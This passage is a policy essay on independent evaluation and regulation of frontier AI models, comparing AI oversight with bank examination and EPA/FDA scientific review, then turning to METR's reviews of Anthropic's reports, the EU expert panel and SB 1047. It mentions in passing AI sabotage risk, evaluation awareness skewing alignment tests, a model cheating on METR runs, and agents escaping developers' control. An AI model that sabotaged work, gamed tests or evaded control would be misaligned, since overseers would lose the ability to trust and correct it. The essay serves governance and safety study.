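Registration would be the easiest measure to borrow. Before testing, a developer would file its planned tests, the model version and the scoring rules with an outside body. The body would keep the filing sealed until release so that rivals learned nothing early, and then publish it. This would take a developer a few days of staff time. Registration would expose missing tests and rules that changed after the scores came in, but it could not show how hard the testers tried.

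A stronger remedy would have the developer keep paying for evaluations but no longer choose the evaluators. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. In the United States, national banks pay fees to a government office, which hires the examiners, decides what they look at and can order a bank to change its practices. A similar system for AI would need a law that sets a compulsory fee, has a public body assign evaluators to companies, and gives those evaluators the right to see documents and interview staff without the company's permission. Courts already have part of that last power. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state called a loss of control, and the judge in such a case can order the defendant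 to hand over internal records that no evaluator has seen.

Money would probably not be the main obstacle. Anthropic's share of the Accenture plan is at least $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in six months. If Anthropic paid that sum into a common fund, it would support far more evaluators than now exist, and none of them would depend on Anthropic's approval. Finding them would be harder, because most people with the right skills work for the developers or for the few organisations that already test models, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of them. A government would also struggle to match the companies' salaries.

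Testing would also delay releases. If testing began only when a model was finished, 20 working days would take up about a third of the time between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by starting during training, but a rule that lets them finish before release would still sometimes hold back a harmless model.

The public body might also do the job badly. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve examiners had already recorded more than 30 problems that the bank had not fixed. The examiners had access and legal power and did not depend on the bank's goodwill, but they had not pressed it hard enough. METR's team at Anthropic can publish its complaints, which bank examiners normally can't, so it would be sensible for a law creating official AI examiners to let them publish too.

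## Expert review and disputes over the evidence

Evaluators who publicly criticize a company's evidence should expect others to look for faults in their own. In the early 2000s Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, published studies with colleagues showing that low levels of atrazine, a common weedkiller, disrupted frogs' hormones. Wagner (2005), in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, describes how the affected industries asked the EPA to leave these studies out of its risk assessment, arguing that the agency had not approved Hayes's protocol and that nobody had yet validated his results.

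The EPA had not approved any protocol for studying hormone disruption, so the objection would have excluded every study on the subject, however good. Wagner, a law professor, thinks the industry was really disputing how much proof the agency should require before it acts. That is a policy question, but the industry presented it as a question about the quality of Hayes's science.

The industry used the Data Quality Act, which lets people ask federal agencies to correct information they publish. According to Jasanoff (2006), in *Transparency in Public Science*, the industry lobbyist Jim Tozzi wrote the Act, a two-sentence provision in a huge spending bill from 2000, and his organisation then petitioned the EPA over atrazine. Syngenta, the manufacturer, had also turned to a private firm for further studies. The EPA's scientific advisers heavily criticised those studies, but the agency still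 chose to keep monitoring atrazine instead of restricting it further. The "good science" laws exempt much of companies' own research, so a company can attack a public study under rules that often don't apply to its own.

AI developers could easily use the argument about protocols. No regulator has approved a test of whether a model can help somebody make a weapon or whether it hides its intentions. If a state fined a developer based on an outside test, the developer could correctly object that the test had no official standing.

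Attacking a study is usually easier than defending it. Every study depends on some assumptions that nobody has checked separately, because checking them would take more studies with their own assumptions. Scientists in a field informally agree to accept certain methods and get on with their work. A critic only has to point to one unsupported choice, but the researcher has to explain to a judge or an official why the whole field accepts it. Jasanoff calls this kind of attack deconstruction.

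Some challenges to evidence improve the science, though. American courts accepted DNA identification almost without question in dozens of criminal trials until the late 1980s, when experts in cases such as *People v. Castro* began to challenge the testing companies' methods. Judges rejected the evidence, and laboratories then standardised their tests and made them much more reliable. AIDS patients also persuaded researchers to drop some unnecessarily restrictive rules in drug trials.

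Many of the scientists who disputed the harm from tobacco or the causes of climate change were well qualified, so an official can't tell useful criticism from obstruction by checking critics' qualifications. Jasanoff suggests looking at whether special interests pay the critics, and whether the critics' own claims have passed tests as strict as the ones they demand of others. She also wants "stopping rules", which end a debate when further delay would endanger people.

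### Four disputes

In her 1993 article, Jasanoff compared four disputes in which American agencies had sought scientific advice. She sorted agencies' procedures by who makes the first assessment of the risk, and by whether the evidence then goes through an informal process, like the making of a rule, or a formal one, like a trial. Her four cases fill the boxes like this:

| | Informal process | Court-like process |
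|---|---|---|
| **Outside scientists assess the risk first** | Sulphites (FDA) | Aspartame (FDA) |
| **Agency staff assess the risk first** | Ozone (EPA) | Alar (EPA) |

Restaurants used sulphites to stop salad and other foods from turning brown. After doctors reported the allergic reactions, the FDA asked a federation of biology societies to review the evidence. The federation's panel drafted a report recommending warning labels, then held a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and scientists. The panel still thought sulphites safe for most people, but it no longer thought labels were enough, because they would not protect sensitive people everywhere they might eat. It recommended banning sulphites on some foods, most notably the fresh produce in salad bars, and the FDA agreed.

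The FDA set up a Public Board of Inquiry to review the sweetener aspartame. Three scientists acted as judges, others gave evidence, and scientists rather than lawyers asked the questions. The board was fairly good at bringing disagreements into the open. It concluded that the manufacturer should do more tests to find out whether aspartame caused brain tumours, but the FDA approved some uses without waiting for them. Critics suspected the board of bias, and lawyers complained that its findings had no clear legal status and did not cite the record. Jasanoff suggests that the approval may have gone smoothly because the FDA felt free to ignore the board.

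In the ozone dispute of the late 1970s, the EPA tried to bypass its official advisers, who had criticised its proposed air quality standard. It labelled some of the questions as policy and turned to a second committee, led by a scientist known for favouring strict health protection. The American Petroleum Institute sued. The court called the failure to consult the official advisers serious but upheld the standard.

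When the EPA next reviewed the standard, its staff met with the advisory committee at least twice, once to discuss the summary of the science and again to discuss the reasons for the proposed limit. The agency also let the committee discuss what counts as an "adverse health effect" and how to estimate the risk. This time the committee backed the agency, including on a method that had concerned the previous committee.

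The review of Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples, went worst. EPA staff concluded from animal studies that Alar posed a significant cancer risk and recommended taking it off the market promptly. The agency's Scientific Advisory Panel, whose role in pesticide cases resembles a judge's, found all the studies too flawed to support an estimate of the risk. The EPA felt it could only ask Uniroyal, the manufacturer, for new studies. Environmental groups sued to force faster action and lost on procedural grounds.

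Uniroyal's new tests apparently confirmed that Alar caused cancer, and the EPA got a lot of bad publicity. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, published its own risk estimate, based partly on the studies the panel had rejected. The public believed the environmental group over the EPA. Uniroyal withdrew Alar under consumer pressure, and environmentalists suspected that the panel had sided with the industry.

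### Negotiation or a science court

Some reformers wanted to make scientific disputes more like trials. In 1976 a presidential advisory group published a plan for an experimental "science court", in which experts would argue opposing cases before scientist-judges. The judges would rule only on the facts and leave policy to politicians. Weinberg had also thought that legal procedures suited the questions he called trans-scientific.

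Cross-examination in a science court can expose a weak study, and a published ruling on the facts would make it harder for politicians to pretend that the science supported them. Jasanoff objects that the court would first have to separate fact from policy, which she thinks is impossible for many disputed questions. A contest also gives each side a reason to attack the other's evidence and no reason to concede a point. She expects people to accept an interpretation of the evidence sooner if they helped work it out than if they only fought over it.

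In Jasanoff's account, scientists and officials still have different jobs when they negotiate. Agencies got into trouble in the 1970s by acting on their own scientific analyses without outside support, and in the Alar case the EPA made the opposite mistake and let the scientists' verdict determine its decision. She would let advisers discuss questions on the border between science and policy, as they did in the second ozone review, but leave the decision to officials.

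Judges sometimes enforce this division. An FDA panel agreed with the agency that certain colour additives posed a negligible cancer risk. A federal court held in 1987 that the panel's opinion made no difference, because Congress had banned any colour additive that causes cancer, however small the risk.

Jasanoff also prefers that agencies pick scientists who hold a range of views, rather than give interest groups their own seats on advisory committees. Scientists strongly opposed a plan to give industry and environmental groups seats on the EPA's Science Advisory Board, and she is wary of such plans because a committee that looks political can't certify that the science is sound. She wants agencies to consult their advisers early, since the two drift apart if they work separately for long.

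### What four cases can show

Jasanoff uses one case for each box, and the cases differ in much more than procedure. People who reacted badly to sulphites fell ill soon after eating them, so doctors could identify the cause, and restaurants could stop using sulphites on lettuce fairly cheaply. Alar threatened to cause cancers years later, at doses too low to study directly, so agreeing about it would have been harder under any procedure.

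Aspartame is a poor test of the science court for another reason. Some observers thought the hearing was more like a scientific seminar, since nobody argued for or against approval.

The two ozone reviews are better evidence, because the same agency dealt with the same pollutant in two different ways. But Jasanoff acknowledges that the EPA had also greatly improved its method for estimating the risk by the second review, so some advisers may simply have found the new work more convincing. She cites the transcripts of their meetings as evidence that the friendlier discussions helped too.

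Jasanoff usually judges expert review by whether people accept the result. The Alar panel failed by that standard, but it may have been right about the studies it was given. A badly designed experiment can point to the right answer, and the panel could not know that the next set of tests would produce the same result.

Negotiation can also conceal disagreement. A committee member who thinks the evidence is weak may accept softer wording in exchange for a change elsewhere, and the official who reads the final report will see only agreement. The agency's choice of members matters even more. Nearly all the experts on the sulphite panel had already advised the FDA on sensitivity to sulphites, so they knew the subject and the FDA presumably knew their views. In the first ozone review, the EPA sought a committee more sympathetic to its proposal. Jasanoff admits that her preferred way of choosing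 experts gives the agency a lot of freedom and depends on the integrity of its staff.

So her cases support only the conclusion that a court-like hearing is a poor way to settle how much evidence is enough, not that negotiation leads to the truth more often. An agency that negotiates could guard against false agreement by publishing its advisers' first comments and any dissents along with the final text.

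### Who reviews evidence about AI models

In Jasanoff's boxes, either an agency or its outside experts assess the risk. In AI, the company usually makes the assessment, and most outside review consists of comments on it.

METR, the nonprofit whose evaluators now work inside Anthropic, has done the most of this kind of review. In 2025 Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work, and METR (2025) published a review. METR (2026) then reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it considered several of the supporting claims weak and thought that evaluation awareness might have distorted the alignment tests. Those tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected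 that they might have missed more.

METR reviews whether Anthropic's evidence is adequate and its reasoning sound. Judges review regulators' decisions in much the same way, and Jasanoff noticed that scientific advisers do too. They ask whether the agency considered all the relevant data and whether its conclusions follow from that data.

METR's review of Anthropic's February report on automated research shows how a reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. Besides doubting the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself. METR wrote that, with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed in the end because of its own evaluations and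 because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a whole field of research.

In both reviews of Opus 4.6, METR relied partly on what had happened since the release. This is good evidence about the model, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release it. Reviews done after a release can help with the next decision and may find a mistake in time to limit the damage, but they cannot show whether the first decision was justified at the time.

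The reviews do avoid the problem of hidden disagreement. METR expected Anthropic to revise both reports in response, so it published one review of the original text and another of the expected revision. It recommends the review of the original, which lets readers see what METR objected to before the two organisations had discussed it.

METR can review only what a company shows it, and Anthropic decides when to ask for a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report. thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so, although SecureBio later began to review one chapter.

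In early 2026 METR also tried doing the first assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers' control. All four companies took part. This assessment is closer to the sulphite panel, because the outsiders chose how to frame the question as well as how to answer it.

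The European Union has the only official body of this kind with formal legal powers over AI models. On 1 June, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of a Scientific Panel of 60 experts, who serve two-year terms and advise the AI Office. Panel members may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider, according to Agence Europe, and they must publish their interests. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

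The panel can do more than advise on request. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a simple majority of members can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model they suspect of posing a specific risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and require changes. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer if a third of its members support this, though the AI Office may refuse. Individual experts can carry out evaluations.

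The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert, a modest stopping rule of the sort Jasanoff wanted. The deadline limits how long officials can argue about the alert, but it doesn't oblige them to act.

The Commission also followed her advice, perhaps unknowingly, by keeping interest groups off the scientific panel. Companies and campaigners sit with academics on a separate Advisory Forum, which has 174 members, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The panel still holds hearings with interested groups and publishes the records.

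The Commission selected the panel for expertise and took account of nationality and gender. Jasanoff wanted a balance of scientific and philosophical views, which is harder to arrange. An expert who would rather restrict ten harmless models than miss one dangerous one will read an ambiguous test differently from a colleague with the opposite preference, and an expert's nationality doesn't help to predict that preference.

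The ban on contracts with developers also has a drawback, because the people who know most about testing frontier models often work for organisations that developers pay. One panel member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which charges the companies whose models it tests. If officials applied the ban to everyone whose employer had such a contract, the panel would lose some of its most experienced testers.

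| Review | Who assesses the risk first | How the review works | Nearest of Jasanoff's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | METR comments, Anthropic revises, METR publishes its verdict | Ozone, second review |
| METR's report on four developers | METR | Companies supply information and can redact some of it | Sulphites, without the public meeting |
| The EU panel's advice to the AI Office | The developer, then the AI Office | Opinions and discussion | Ozone, second review |
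| The EU panel's alerts | The panel | Members vote, then the AI Office decides | Sulphites |
| Written dissents that OpenAI has proposed for training runs | OpenAI's training team | A colleague argues the other side, and the team must reply | Alar, although everybody involved works for OpenAI |

In the first row, the company takes the agency's place, and it faces weaker consequences for ignoring its reviewers. Someone could have sued the EPA, as the oil industry did, if it had ignored its ozone advisers again, whereas the worst Anthropic faces for ignoring METR is a critical review.

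The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security and independent evaluations. The Commission can enforce these requests by fining companies for misleading answers. If it evaluated a model itself, the developer might well contest the results, and the Office would have to defend its testing methods, much as the EPA had to defend its assumptions about cancer.

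### Asking for more evidence

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a weapon the model helped to make.

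Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Several members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

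Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, see this as part of a wider movement. They quote Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted no new rules until people understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. They also quote an article by seventeen researchers, who said "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence.

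Their main objection is that the evidence has to be actively sought. Developers hold most of it and have reasons to keep it private. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to keep written records of dangers that an opponent could later use in court. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, and those successes made engineers more willing to discount safety warnings.

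Casper and colleagues compare the demand for proof with the tactics of older industries. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, called the science too uncertain to justify drastic measures in 1990. Casper and colleagues print these remarks and one from the 2024 letter against SB 1047 with the subjects removed, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped the company delay regulation and later regretted it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

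The passages sound alike, but in 1965 the evidence against tobacco was already strong, and the US Surgeon General had reported the year before that smoking caused lung cancer. In 2024 no AI model had caused mass casualties, so someone who said there was little evidence of such harm could have been sincere and correct. A better comparison is the damage to the ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention. Scientists predicted that damage before anyone detected it, and people looked for it because of the prediction.

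They also note that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose, and that a disclaimer added later did not name the companies. That omission was wrong and gives readers a reason to check the argument carefully. But it doesn't make the argument false, and many people with no financial interest in AI agree with it.

Their most useful suggestion is to divide regulations into two types. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with its model, for example by banning a release. Process rules govern how the developer works, for example by requiring it to register its models, assess their risks, hire outside evaluators or report incidents. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They propose fifteen such rules. They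 also defend legal thresholds based on computing power, because a badly drawn threshold under a process rule can at worst cause unnecessary paperwork.

This explains part of the dispute over SB 1047, which contained both types of rule. The demand for evidence was a fair objection to the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, but a weak one to its requirements for safety plans and audits. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on process rules and does not ban any release.

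Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that process rules burden companies, and they reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. The second is that the resulting information will lead to stricter rules, and they reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found it persuasive, which is the purpose of evidence. These replies are convincing for companies like OpenAI, but less so for a smaller company that a computing threshold covers by mistake.

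### Acting on weak tests

People who want strong evidence before regulating have a better argument when a rule would restrict a model because of its test scores. For example, a law banning models with a time horizon above 100 hours might or might not have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

A law that required convincing proof of safety would have problems too. METR thought Anthropic's report on automated research was inadequate but reached the correct conclusion. Under such a law, an official who read only the report would have had good reason to restrict Opus 4.6, but in METR's view the restriction would have prevented almost no risk. It would have pushed Anthropic to write a better report, which has some value, but it would also have kept a useful model from Anthropic's customers.

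A legislature can also act on weak evidence in ways that are easy to undo. For example, it can require a developer to limit a model to vetted customers for three months while outsiders repeat a doubtful test. If the test turns out to be wrong, this does far less harm than a permanent ban. Wagner proposes that before officials judge a challenge to a study's quality, they should decide whether the challenger disagrees with the science or with the policy. A developer that says "this test is unreliable" may mean that the test has a fault, which testers can look into, or that no test should be allowed to delay its product.

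Asking for more evidence can cause delay even when the request is sincere. After its panel rejected the studies of Alar, the EPA made the manufacturer, Uniroyal, produce better ones, and Casper and colleagues would probably approve. But farmers went on spraying apples with Alar while Uniroyal ran the tests. A process rule can therefore become a way to put off a decision unless it sets a deadline and specifies what happens to the product if the evidence is late or still unclear.
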